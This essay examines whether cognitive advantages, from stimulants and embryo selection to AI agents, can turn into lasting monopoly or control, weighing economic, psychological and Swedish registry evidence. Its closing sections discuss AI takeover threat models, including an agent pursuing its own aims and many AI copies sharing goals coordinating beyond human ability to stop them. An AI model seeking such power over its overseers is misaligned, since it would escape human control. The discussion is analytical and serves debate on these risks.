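# Cognitive enhancement and concentrated power: whether an advantage in intelligence can produce lasting monopoly and control over rivals

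## What cognitive enhancement is and why it might concentrate power

Cognitive enhancement is any improvement in the ability to acquire, store, process or use information. Coffee is a weak form and schooling a strong one; other forms include drugs, software and AI systems. Since at least the 1990s, writers on the subject have worried that if only a few had a large enhancement, they would end up controlling everyone else. Those few could be firms, states or AI systems as well as people with altered brains. One that drew conclusions much faster and better than those it dealt with might win most of its bargains, drive out its competitors and become impossible to displace. Economists, psychologists and historians have evidence on parts of this argument, though most of them collected it for other reasons.

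*Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009) defines cognitive enhancement as strengthening or extending the mind's core capacities by improving the systems, inside or outside the head, that process information. These capacities are perception, attention, understanding, memory and the reasoning that guides action. *Cognitive Enhancement* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009) starts from the same definition but adds that an enhancement must improve a general capacity, such as memory, rather than only add specific knowledge, such as a tax code. Bostrom and Sandberg apply this requirement loosely, since they also count software that does one job well.

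The definition covers four different kinds of enhancement. Biomedical enhancement changes the body. Some healthy people, for example, take modafinil, a drug originally meant for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, to stay alert and concentrate. External tools do part of the mental work outside the body, as when data-mining software finds patterns in more records than anyone could read. Better organisation lets many minds think together, as in a prediction market, where people bet on future events and the price of a bet combines what they all know. The fourth kind is AI, and the most relevant example is an AI agent, a system that acts on someone's behalf and could, for instance, negotiate with a thousand suppliers at once.

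AI fits the definition a little awkwardly. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* (Prince, 2026) lists AI-driven devices as one kind of enhancement, alongside drugs, brain implants and gene editing. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* (Bostrom and Roache, 2008) mentions vastly superhuman machines only in a footnote, as an extreme case whose special risks it does not discuss. An AI agent that does what its owner wants is a tool, and any power it wins belongs to the owner, but an agent that pursued its own aims would hold that power itself.

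A person can be cognitively enhanced and still be less able than most people. Bostrom and Roache give the example of someone whose cognitive ability is two standard deviations below the average, roughly the bottom 2 per cent, and whom a treatment raises to one standard deviation below. That is a big improvement, but it still leaves the person behind about five people in six. Power depends on how people compare with others, so the argument is about a processing advantage: the ability to draw better conclusions, or draw them faster, from information that others could also have. People born clever have this advantage, and so do firms that have always employed good analysts. Evidence about them is therefore relevant even though nobody enhanced them.

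### Knowing more, processing better, owning more

Suppose two firms want to buy a bankrupt haulage company. On Monday the administrator gives both firms the same 30,000 pages of documents and asks for sealed bids by Friday. Lease terms somewhere in those pages determine whether the company is worth £10 million or £4 million, and the two values are equally likely beforehand. Only the first firm can read all the pages in time.

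The second firm has to rely on the average value, £7 million, and bids £6.5 million, hoping to make half a million. The first firm can guess how an uninformed rival will reason, so it bids a little over £7 million if the leases are good and less than £4 million if they are bad. The second firm therefore wins only when the leases are bad, and then it pays £6.5 million for the company and loses £2.5 million.

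Neither firm had a secret on Monday. A law forcing the administrator to disclose everything would have changed nothing, because the administrator had already done so. Bostrom and Roache similarly argue in *Smart Policy* that accurate food labels help people choose well only if they can also remember, weigh and use the information. By Friday, though, the first firm's better processing had given it knowledge that the second lacked. Given a month, the second firm would have found the leases too, and the advantage would have gone.

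Owning more is a separate advantage. A third bidder with plenty of money and no analysts could outbid both firms and absorb the loss, or could hire the first firm's analysts. Firms can spend money on processing and use that processing to earn more money, so the two advantages are hard to separate in real data. If the most powerful firms have the best data departments, that alone does not show whether the power or the departments came first.

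### Some terms from economics

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on others not having it. Height is close to a pure case. Bostrom and Roache point out that a taller man may gain some social advantage, but if everybody grew three inches, nobody would be better off. Intelligence is only partly positional. It helps people compete for university places and good jobs, but it also helps them understand the world, make plans and solve problems whose solutions benefit everyone. The chapter *The Social and Economic Impacts of Cognitive Enhancements* (2011) contrasts such social and economic gains with the fear that enhancement will divide society.

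Where the value is purely positional, one person's gain is another's equal loss, and Bostrom and Sandberg expect an arms race in which people spend heavily just to keep up. Institutions partly determine how much of intelligence's value is positional. Prince criticises any society that treats intelligence as what makes people deserve resources. In such a society, a given gain in test scores would bring more benefit to the person who gained it and more harm to others than it would elsewhere. The positional part matters for the argument about power, because a drug that made everybody equally better at bargaining would put nobody ahead.

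Information asymmetry exists when one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not, such as a used-car seller who knows that the gearbox is failing. Market transparency is the extent to which participants can see and understand prices, quality and one another's conduct. A fish market with its prices chalked on a board is fairly transparent. A market where every customer gets a private quote for a slightly different bundle is much less so, even if nobody lies.

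The OECD's *The Evolving Concept of Market Power in the Digital Economy* (2022) defines market power as a firm's ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it. *Market Power* (Haltom, 2015) explains that competition normally prevents this because a firm that overcharges loses its customers to other firms. When customers have no alternative, overcharging transfers money from them to the seller. Economists worry more that the firm produces too little, so that people who value the product at more than it costs to produce go without it. Monopoly, in which there is only one seller, is the extreme case.

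Market power is different from skill at bargaining. A gifted antiques dealer may get the better of every customer and still have very little market power, because the next customer can always try the shop across the road. An argument that clever bargaining leads to monopoly is incomplete without an explanation of what happens to competing shops.

### Where the worry comes from

Lee Silver, a geneticist at Princeton, imagined a future that later writers argue with. *It's not the meek who will inherit* (1998) describes the United States in 2350. One American in ten belongs to the GenRich, a hereditary class that carries synthetic genes and controls the economy, the media, entertainment and the knowledge industry. Everyone else, called Naturals, does low-paid service work and labouring, and their state schools teach only the skills those jobs need. Natural families could once buy their children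 a place in the upper class, but few still manage it because the genetic distance has grown. Nine in ten of the story's mixed couples are infertile, and its scientists expect two separate species by the end of the millennium.

In Silver's essay, nobody plans this. Parents drive it because they want their children to do well, and governments cannot stop them. A clinic needs only small laboratory equipment and costs about as much to run as any small business, whereas a nuclear weapon costs billions and needs materials that states control. Silver explains much less about how the GenRich came to own everything. Some of them are athletes and musicians, so superior thinking cannot be the whole explanation. Inherited money plainly accounts for much of it, since GenRich parents pay for the genes and then for the private schools.

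Bostrom and Roache write in their 2008 chapter that people with radically enhanced minds might gain vast advantages in income, strategic planning and the ability to influence others, and that such an elite might come to hold "socially significant amounts of power". They then describe a more deliberate version of Silver's worry, in which the enhanced band together and use their superior skills to dominate and exploit the rest. They call this possibility rather far-fetched because of who benefits most from enhancers and how gradually the differences would spread through a population.

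Most of the debate that followed concerned inequality and what to do about it. Veit (2018), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Threat of Inequality*, quotes the passage about an enhanced elite and then sets out the usual objection in steps: enhancement makes existing inequality worse, inequality harms society, policy makers should prohibit new technologies that harm society, and so they should prohibit enhancement. Veit attacks each step. The argument about power is a stronger prediction than the claim about inequality, because incomes could grow much more unequal without anyone gaining control over anyone else. It also includes no recommendation, so someone could accept it and still oppose a ban.

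### The argument in six premises

Neither Silver's story nor the passage on the elite spells out the road from a better mind to lasting control. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. Some actor gets a large enhancement that others lack.
2. The actor wins more from its deals and contests.
3. It can make its dealings hard for others to see through.
4. Its gains compound into monopoly.
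5. It can hold rivals down.
6. The result lasts.

A chain like this can be weaker than it looks. If each of the six premises has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole chain has only about a 26% chance (0.8^6). These figures are only illustrative, and the conclusion doesn't strictly need all six premises. An actor might gain a lasting monopoly openly and without acting against its rivals, so premises 3 and 5 make the outcome more likely but aren't essential. Without them, the chance rises to about 41% (0.8^4). If only premise 6 failed, there would still be a temporary monopoly.

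*Premise 1 is that some people have a large enhancement that others lack.* Large measured gains across many kinds of task would support this premise if price, secrecy or scarce equipment kept other people from getting them. Small gains would count against it, as would gains that go mostly to people who perform worst to begin with. Bostrom and Sandberg ask whether future enhancements will be expensive, like good schools, or cheap, like caffeine, and how much training people will need to make full use of them. Veit adds that if an enhancement reliably raised earnings, banks would probably lend people the money for it, as they do for education.

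*Premise 2, winning more.* Evidence for this premise could come from theorems showing that the better processor can secure a larger share, experiments that pit abler players against less able ones, and statistics linking ability to income and office. But in some contests, extra ability stops helping. Two adults who know noughts and crosses will draw every time, however brilliant one of them is, and the premise would be doubtful if much of economic and political life were like that. It would also be weaker if clever people mostly used their ability to make deals better for both sides. In *Smart Policy* Bostrom and Roache cite experiments in which people of higher cognitive ability cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to cheat although both do better if neither does.

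*Premise 3 is that others cannot see through enhanced people's dealings.* A buyer who suspects a trick can offer less or walk away, which limits what the seller can gain by deception. The premise would gain support from markets where more sophisticated sellers write more complicated terms and buyers keep overpaying without realising it. The advantage would shrink if buyers could get cheap help from a comparison site, a regulator or their own software, or if honest sellers could win customers simply by being easy to understand.

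*Premise 4, gains that compound.* Veit quotes the bioethicist Erik Parens, who wrote in 1998 that people with resources will get new technologies first and that the technologies will make them stronger competitors for more resources. Whether their lead keeps growing depends on whether the gains repeat. An actor that gains 10 per cent once stays 10 per cent ahead. If it grows by 10 per cent a year while an initially equal rival grows by 5, it will be about ten times the rival's size after fifty years. This requires each round of winnings to buy a further improvement that is worth its price, and Veit doubts that this is a safe assumption. A sports car would deliver pizzas faster, but the pizzeria would probably do better to hire more staff. Even if the lead does keep growing, the wealth it brings leads to monopoly only if customers lose their alternatives. The relevant evidence is therefore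 whether firms that process information best end up with larger market shares and higher prices relative to cost, and whether new competitors still enter the market.

*Premise 5, holding rivals down.* This premise holds that the stronger side can stop a competitor from growing, as well as outgrow it. Examples would be a firm that uses its own data to spot young challengers early and buys or copies them, or a government that reads its opponents' letters and breaks up their organisations. In both cases the stronger side must see the threat before it matures and have some means of acting on what it sees. Cases where weaker parties combined against a better-informed opponent would count against the premise, as would laws that kept an actor from using what it knew.

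*Premise 6 is that the result lasts.* "Lasts" needs a length of time attached, since a firm that leads for eight years and a dynasty that rules for three centuries pose different problems. A lead, the gap in capability between the most capable actor and the next, tends to last if its holder can pass it on or use it to get further ahead, as Silver's families do with each generation of children. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from those who have it first to everyone else, shrinks the lead as employees leave, rivals copy and prices fall. Diffusion is slow in Silver's scenario, where some Natural families were still buying their way into the GenRich in the 23rd century, a hundred years or more after genetic enhancement had been perfected.

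## How large present enhancements are and who can get them

Premise 1 requires a large enhancement that most people can't get. The drugs that healthy people take to think better don't have large effects. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared modafinil, methylphenidate (Ritalin) or d-amphetamine with a placebo. The volunteers were healthy and rested, and usually took tests of memory, attention and self-control within a few hours of the dose.

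The pooled results are standardised mean differences, which are the gap between average scores on drug and placebo divided by the spread of scores. The overall effect was 0.12 for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate. Someone who would score in the middle of the group on placebo would rise to about the 55th percentile on modafinil and the 58th on methylphenidate. Methylphenidate had larger effects on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42), but made almost no difference to switching between tasks. Modafinil clearly improved only one ability, updating working memory (0.28).

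Roberts and colleagues conclude that d-amphetamine produces no improvement, which is a little too strong. The drug's estimated effect was 0.21, but results varied so much across studies that the true average could lie between -0.06 and 0.47. The pooled figures may also be too high, because another 22 papers lacked usable data and many of them had found no effect.

Remembering a word list is very different from winning a negotiation. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a harder task called the knapsack problem, in which the player sees items with different weights and values and must pick the most valuable set that a bag can hold. As in planning a delivery route, the number of possible combinations soon becomes too large to check. Each of the forty participants took all three drugs and a placebo, one per session, at least a week apart. Neither they nor the experimenters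 knew which one they were getting.

Participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs didn't significantly change that. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones on placebo. They also moved more items in and out of the bag, but each move gained them less, and the final value was slightly lower. Their first attempts at filling the bag were more random.

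The drugs also tended to reverse how people ranked. Those whose moves were better than average on placebo tended to make worse than average moves on the drugs, and vice versa. The correlation was -0.43 for methylphenidate and -0.55 for modafinil. The evidence is thin, because it comes from forty people doing one kind of puzzle, but the results give no reason to expect that a pill would increase a talented dealmaker's lead.

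Much bigger gains are possible on narrow tasks. Bostrom and Roache noted in 2009 that biomedical methods typically improved performance on some test by 10 to 20 per cent, while mnemonic tricks could improve specific kinds of memorisation by more than 1,000 per cent. But anyone can learn the tricks, and they are of little use for anything else.

### Choosing an embryo by its score

Embryo selection is closer to what Silver had in mind, although it doesn't edit any genes. A couple produces several embryos through IVF. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA, and a company calculates its polygenic score for intelligence. The score adds up a very large number of genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it was associated with intelligence in studies of hundreds of thousands of people. The couple then chooses the embryo with the highest score for implantation.

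Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, worked out how much this should help. They defined the gain as the difference between the top-scoring embryo and the average embryo of the same couple. In their model, it comes to

expected gain = 15 × r × 0.71 × m

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. The 0.71 (one over the square root of two) is included because siblings' scores vary less than strangers'. The last term, m, is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, which is 1.16 for five draws. The 2019 score explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in IQ, so r was about 0.21, and five embryos give a gain of about 2.6 points. Karavani and colleagues estimated the gain at roughly 2.5 points.

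A typical IVF cycle produces about five embryos, and having many more would add little to the gain from selection. An extra embryo helps only if it scores higher than all the earlier ones, and the chance of that falls from one in ten for the tenth embryo to one in a hundred for the hundredth. Karavani and colleagues approximate the gain as growing with the square root of the logarithm of the number of embryos, which means a thousand embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain from ten. An exact calculation from the bell curve gives about 2.1 times.

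The gain is proportional to r, so a more accurate score produces a larger gain. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, announced a new model that it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". That is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Few parents would have picked the worst one, so a fairer comparison is between the best embryo and the average. The company puts that gap at about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. Those figures fit the formula if, as Nucleus reports, its score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation in ability between siblings.

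| Embryos | Gain with the 2019 score (IQ points) | Gain with Nucleus's claimed accuracy (IQ points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 15.0 |

The bottom two rows are hypothetical, since no couple has that many embryos.

The 19 per cent may be optimistic. Nucleus tested its score on siblings of European ancestry using a verbal and numerical reasoning test, then adjusted the result upwards because the test is an imperfect measure. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, a plain-language companion to the 2019 study, warns that such scores work considerably worse in other populations and that parents who select for several traits at once gain less on each. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis, estimates that even the best score of this type would gain an average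 of about 6 points from ten embryos, which is not far below Nucleus's 7.

A bigger problem for parents is that an average gain guarantees little for a particular child. The US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately pick out the smartest embryo, and Freedom Bunker reports that the company said it would appeal. The watchdog could be right even if the 7 points are real. Karavani and colleagues tested genetic scores for height in 28 large families with grown-up children. Such scores predict height much better than they predict IQ, yet the child with the highest score was the tallest in only about a quarter of the families. They also worked through a case in which average parents choose from ten embryos using a genetic score that explains 15 per cent of the variation in IQ. The child's expected IQ is 106, but there is about a one in four chance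 that it will be below 100.

If the 7 points are real and every child gets them, an average child would be at about the 68th percentile. That could help with university admissions, but it is far smaller than the GenRich's advantage.

The price of embryo screening keeps most people from using it. Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports that companies charge up to $50,000, and IVF costs thousands more. Some customers pay less. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* describes a woman who had spent about $10,000 on screening by Nucleus. Live Science (2026) calls the technology unaffordable for most Americans and notes that Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, doesn't cover IVF. According to Michigan Public, the companies have so far scored embryos for hundreds of prospective parents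 and helped create dozens of babies, possibly hundreds. Many of those parents were mainly trying to avoid disease.

Brain implants are also available to few people, but they mostly restore lost abilities. Patients with paralysis use them to move a cursor, type or speak through a computer. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes a man with motor neurone disease whose implant turned his attempts at speech into text that a computer read aloud. It got about 97 per cent of the words right at around 32 words a minute, but ordinary conversation is several times faster.

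### Do the weak or the strong gain more?

An enhancement could be widely available and still help some people much more than others. Bostrom and Roache argued in 2008 that biomedical enhancers help people with low starting ability the most, because it is usually easier to fix a specific deficit than to improve a brain that already works very well. If so, enhancement would narrow differences in ability. They also expected people to choose different enhancements in different amounts, which would produce a continuum instead of two castes. This second point counts more against Silver's story than against premise 1, because one actor far ahead of everyone else would be enough to satisfy the premise.

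The knapsack experiment partly supports them, since the weaker players made better moves on the drugs. Iodine is a much larger example. Bostrom and Roache report that populations short of iodine average 12.5 to 13.5 IQ points lower than others. They put the number of people with the deficiency at about two billion, and the cost of adding iodine to salt at about five cents per person per year. On those figures, preventing the deficiency could bring a larger gain than Nucleus's best case at a tiny fraction of the price, and the benefit goes entirely to people who would otherwise fall behind.

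Michele Loi argues in The Hastings Center's *Cognition Enhancement and Technological Unemployment* (2015) that even cheap cognitive enhancers might widen the gap between workers if they let one highly skilled person do work that used to need several. Loi argues that computers widened this gap even though they became cheap enough for almost everyone. They made creative specialists far more productive while replacing routine office workers, many of whom moved into badly paid service jobs.

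AI already has measurable effects on skilled work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with the ideas of individuals without AI, those of individuals with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher, and those of pairs without AI scored 0.24 higher. One person with AI therefore did at least as well as two without it. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison with the drug studies, but 0.37 is well above the pooled figure for any of the three drugs.

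Experiments have produced different results on who benefits most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30 per cent, while the best became only slightly faster and the quality of their work dropped a little. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so in effect it passed the best agents' habits on to everyone else.

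In Kenya, by contrast, AI advice widened the gap between stronger and weaker businesses. Otis and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave randomly chosen small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and tracked their revenues and profits. The adviser had no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while those whose businesses had been doing badly got about 8 per cent worse. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out.

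The kind of work probably explains much of the disagreement. Most customers' problems have come up before, so an AI assistant can supply an answer that already worked for somebody else. A shop owner who gets five plausible suggestions has to judge which one suits the shop, and poor judgement may be why the business was struggling. Negotiating a merger or running a political campaign seems more like the shop owner's decision. If the same pattern holds there, AI advice would widen gaps in the contests that matter for power, but one experiment with small firms is weak evidence for this. Both studies also used AI much weaker than today's. An agent that carries out the whole plan might depend less on its user's judgement.

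### Price and permission

Parens worries that people with money will get enhancements first, which is mainly a concern about price. Veit suggests that banks would lend for any enhancement that reliably paid off, and argues that employers might provide enhancements, as many already provide free coffee. A modafinil pill costs about as much as a day's supply of good coffee. Veit also expects a ban to leave the poor further behind, because a black market would raise prices.

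Veit has the stronger argument about drugs. The remaining barriers are more about knowledge and connections than money. Healthy people who want a prescription stimulant often need to find a sympathetic doctor, and Bostrom and Roache point out that well-connected and well-informed people are better at this. Those with the most to gain may also be the least likely to ask for one. But a drug that improves performance by about a fifth of a standard deviation for a few hours wouldn't create an elite even if only the rich took it.

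Veit's loans work less well for embryo selection. The parents would borrow now, but any extra earnings would come more than twenty years later and belong to the child, who would not owe the bank anything. Parens's argument is therefore stronger here, at least while the price stays near $50,000. A government could give poorer families access by paying for them, as it pays for schools, and Bostrom and Roache think the benefits to society might justify such a subsidy.

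Low prices and loans don't help rivals when the owner of an enhancement won't sell it. AI developers can use a new model themselves before anyone else has it. Public models are cheap and getting cheaper, but they aren't always the best ones. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that month that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Rival mathematicians could read the proofs but could not buy the model that wrote them.

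Anthropic publicly made a similar choice in April 2026, when it restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so much better at hacking than its predecessors. Only selected organisations could use it, to secure their own software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them. The seven-month estimate compares the model with the trend set by earlier models, so it doesn't measure the lead over the nearest competitor.

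This fits premise 1 better than any of the drugs or embryo tests do, because the improvement was substantial, at least for one dangerous skill, and a company decided who could have it. The advantage was also brief. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

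## Whether more intelligent people end up with more power

If premise 2 is right and the abler side wins more of its deals and contests, people with high intelligence scores should tend to earn more, run bigger organisations and hold higher office. The best evidence comes from Sweden, where for decades nearly every man took an army test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding at about 18. Researchers can match the scores to tax records, company registers and election lists. Because the men took the test before their careers began, career success can't have raised their scores. The main drawback is that the army tested only men.

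Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the scores of about 59,000 of these men with their average wages between the ages of 35 and 45. Better-paid men generally had higher scores, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average score stayed at about one standard deviation above the population's, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1 per cent scored slightly lower than those just below them, although they earned twice as much (Linköping University, 2023).

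Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected some levelling off, because family money and luck also affect careers. They built on a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu, which Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains. In one version, people of varying skill go through many trials, and each success makes the next more likely, as when a good first job leads to a better one. Early luck adds little to the record of the most skilled people, who would succeed nearly every time anyway, but much more to the record of moderately skilled people, who are also far more numerous. Moderately skilled people who were lucky early can therefore outnumber the most skilled at the very top.

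The levelling off may be specific to Sweden. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Their main result, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), is that average ability rises fastest among the highest earners. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, an earlier note on the Finnish data, Terviö (2023) considers several explanations for the difference from Sweden and finds none convincing. Finland and Sweden might draw the line between earnings and capital income differently. The Finnish data also replace each wage in the top 1 per cent with the median for that group, but this should have made the Finnish curve flatter.

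The countries differ less on how clever the top earners are. A score one standard deviation above average is at about the 84th percentile. In Finland, men in the top 1 per cent of earners scored on average at the 80th percentile. In both countries, the best-paid men were clearly brighter than most but not usually exceptional. Wages also leave out income from owning assets. *The Capital Advantage* (Bastani, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) found that this income is more strongly associated with cognitive ability than income from work is.

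### Chief executives and politicians

Chief executives can hire and fire thousands of people or buy a competitor, which gives them power that a highly paid surgeon may not have. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the army records of 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) had a higher cognitive score than 83 per cent of men.

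He stood out more on noncognitive ability, where he was above 92 per cent of men, and he was taller than 74 per cent. An army psychologist had rated noncognitive ability in an interview, looking for emotional stability, persistence, initiative and a willingness to take responsibility. When Adams and colleagues used the three traits to predict who would become a chief executive, noncognitive ability got 58 per cent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. An extra centimetre of height affected the prediction nearly as much as an extra IQ point.

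Cognitive ability still made a large difference to a man's chances of heading a large company. About 17 per cent of large-company heads came from the top 4 per cent of scorers, and 31 per cent came from the bottom three quarters. A man in the top group was therefore about ten times as likely to head a large company as a man in the bottom three quarters. But the published figures imply that only about 140 of the 1.3 million men did so, so even in the top 4 per cent the chance was roughly one in 2,000.

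Many of the cleverest people may not want the job, as Knüpfer and colleagues suggested to Science Norway, but that can't be the whole explanation. Adams and colleagues found that among men whose combination of the three traits was better than that of the median large-company head, a third had gone into management and 3,610 ran smaller companies. The traits don't explain much of the pay either. Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and 9.7 times as much after adjusting for all three traits.

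*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) studied everyone who stood for municipal or national office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010, more than 200,000 people. Among the men with scores from the army's intelligence test, the average rose from losing candidates to councillors to mayors to members of parliament. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the population average and members of parliament 0.84 above it, which is about the 80th percentile. The order doesn't match power exactly, since Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, and municipalities employ a fifth of the country's workforce.

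Coming from a privileged family can't explain most of councillors' advantage in cognitive scores. Dal Bó and colleagues compared councillors with their own siblings and found a gap in scores 70 per cent as large as the gap between councillors and the population. The earnings of councillors' fathers were also spread almost exactly like those of other men. However, siblings also differ in health, ambition and other things that could help both a test score and a political career.

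### Authority, trust and an unpredictable world

Doctors scored highest among the professions that Dal Bó and colleagues compared, and academic economists came second, but neither profession governs Sweden. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues more generally from similar observations. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, and intelligence brings power by definition. If it means skill at abstract reasoning, the claim that it brings power could be false, and Patel points out that the most powerful people aren't the best at abstract reasoning.

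Patel argues that power comes from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. A US president can do a great deal because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate, and an unusual gift for scheming would add little to that power. Games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because they reward strategic reasoning and leave out most of what gives people power in real life. Patel accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives, but notes that developers mostly train AI on valuable tasks such as coding, which have much less to do with power.

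The Swedish records partly support this. For chief executives, the psychologist's rating had more weight than intelligence and height together, as one would expect if leading people mostly meant getting them to cooperate. But height had less weight than intelligence, contrary to Patel's guess that extreme power may be less closely related to abstract intelligence than to height.

People usually gain authority by winning elections, promotions and arguments, and intelligence can help with all of these. A reader replying on Dwarkesh Patel's blog argued that powerful people also need charisma, ambition and a tolerance for risk, but that this doesn't make intelligence a weak input. The reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Similarly, being tall enormously improves a person's chances of getting a professional basketball contract, but the tallest professionals aren't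 reliably the best players, because shorter ones had to be exceptional in some other way to get a contract.

Patel himself forecasts that automated firms will outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", without any single AI outthinking the world. This could still concentrate power, and it would satisfy premise 2 with a firm as the actor.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, give a different reason for expecting intelligence to matter less for leaders. A leader chooses between strategies whose results take years to appear and depend on how thousands of people react. Such results are hard to predict for the same reason as the weather. A supercomputer forecasts tomorrow's weather much better than a rule of thumb, but for a day six months away it can hardly improve on the seasonal average. Extra ability therefore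 helps most over intermediate time horizons. Barak and Edelman think this is why law, medicine and engineering demand higher scores on cognitive tests than running a company or a country.

They conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. To show why, they imagine one firm run entirely by AI and another led by a human with AI engineers and advisers. Both firms use AI for all the work where it helps most, so the all-AI firm has only a small advantage.

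Barak and Edelman also expect long-range planning to be hard to train by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from the rewards. If each step has, say, a 1 per cent risk of leading to a dead end, the system gets through 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts, so on the longer task it would almost never earn a reward to learn from. When they wrote, this kind of training had worked mainly in games. Developers now use it to train agents for long programming tasks, but even a full day of programming is much shorter than a ten-year corporate strategy.

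Their use of the Swedish scores is less convincing. Barak and Edelman argue that if rapid processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average. A simple model shows that this is too much to ask. Suppose that each extra standard deviation of ability multiplies a person's chance of becoming a leader by k. If ability follows a bell curve and leaders are rare, then

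leaders' average ability = ln k

where ln is the natural logarithm and the average is in standard deviations above the population's. Leaders who average +1, close to the figure for Swedish chief executives, imply that k is about 2.7. A person at +3 would then be about 20 times as likely to lead as an average person, yet only about 2 per cent of leaders would score that high, because so few people do. For leaders to average +3, every single standard deviation would have to multiply the chance by 20.

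The argument about prediction is stronger, but it mainly concerns grand strategy. The firms bidding for the haulage company only had to read some leases correctly within a week. A firm that won hundreds of such bids could grow very rich without forecasting anything ten years ahead.

### Beyond the human range

The median head of a large company scores about 14 IQ points higher than the average Swedish man. That is twice the gain Nucleus claims for choosing the best of ten embryos, but far smaller than the enhancements people worry about most. Nobody can tell from these records whether the benefits of extra ability level off above the human range or grow faster.

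People who expect the advantages of intelligence to grow often compare humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans and are stronger for their size, but human brains are about three times as large. Humans now decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. Bostrom made the same point about gorillas in *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument is that if a difference in brains gave one species this much control over another, something as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above chimpanzees could have similar control over us.

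Barak and Edelman object that humans' ability to pass on knowledge arguably matters more than the difference in intelligence between an individual human and an individual chimpanzee. Hunter-gatherers had brains at least as large as ours but didn't build telescopes. Newton got further than Archimedes because he could start from what others had since discovered, not because he was cleverer. On this view, humans control the planet because they have accumulated knowledge over thousands of years, and one very clever individual wouldn't gain anything like the same power.

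This is a good objection to the idea of a lone genius who rules everyone, but intelligence is still part of the explanation. A chimpanzee raised among people would not learn physics, because learning from others and adding to what they know takes mental abilities that chimpanzees mostly lack. A modest improvement in individual brains may have made it possible for knowledge to accumulate.

Barak and Edelman doubt that another threshold of that kind lies above us, and draw an analogy with computers. Once a computing system passes a fairly low threshold of complexity, it can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. They suggest that humans have passed a similar threshold and that, with language, printing and the internet, we are now limited by the resources of the whole group. But speed still matters in many contests because they have deadlines, as the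 bidding for the haulage company did.

The objection from culture also applies less well to AI than to an enhanced person. An enhanced person starts life knowing nothing, learns from the same books as everybody else and needs other people's help to do anything on a large scale. A new AI system has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and its owner can run many copies of it. Another reader, replying to Patel, argues that thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals could work together in ways that humans would struggle to stop. Human leaders need authority because their followers want different things, so copies that share the same goals might need much less of it.

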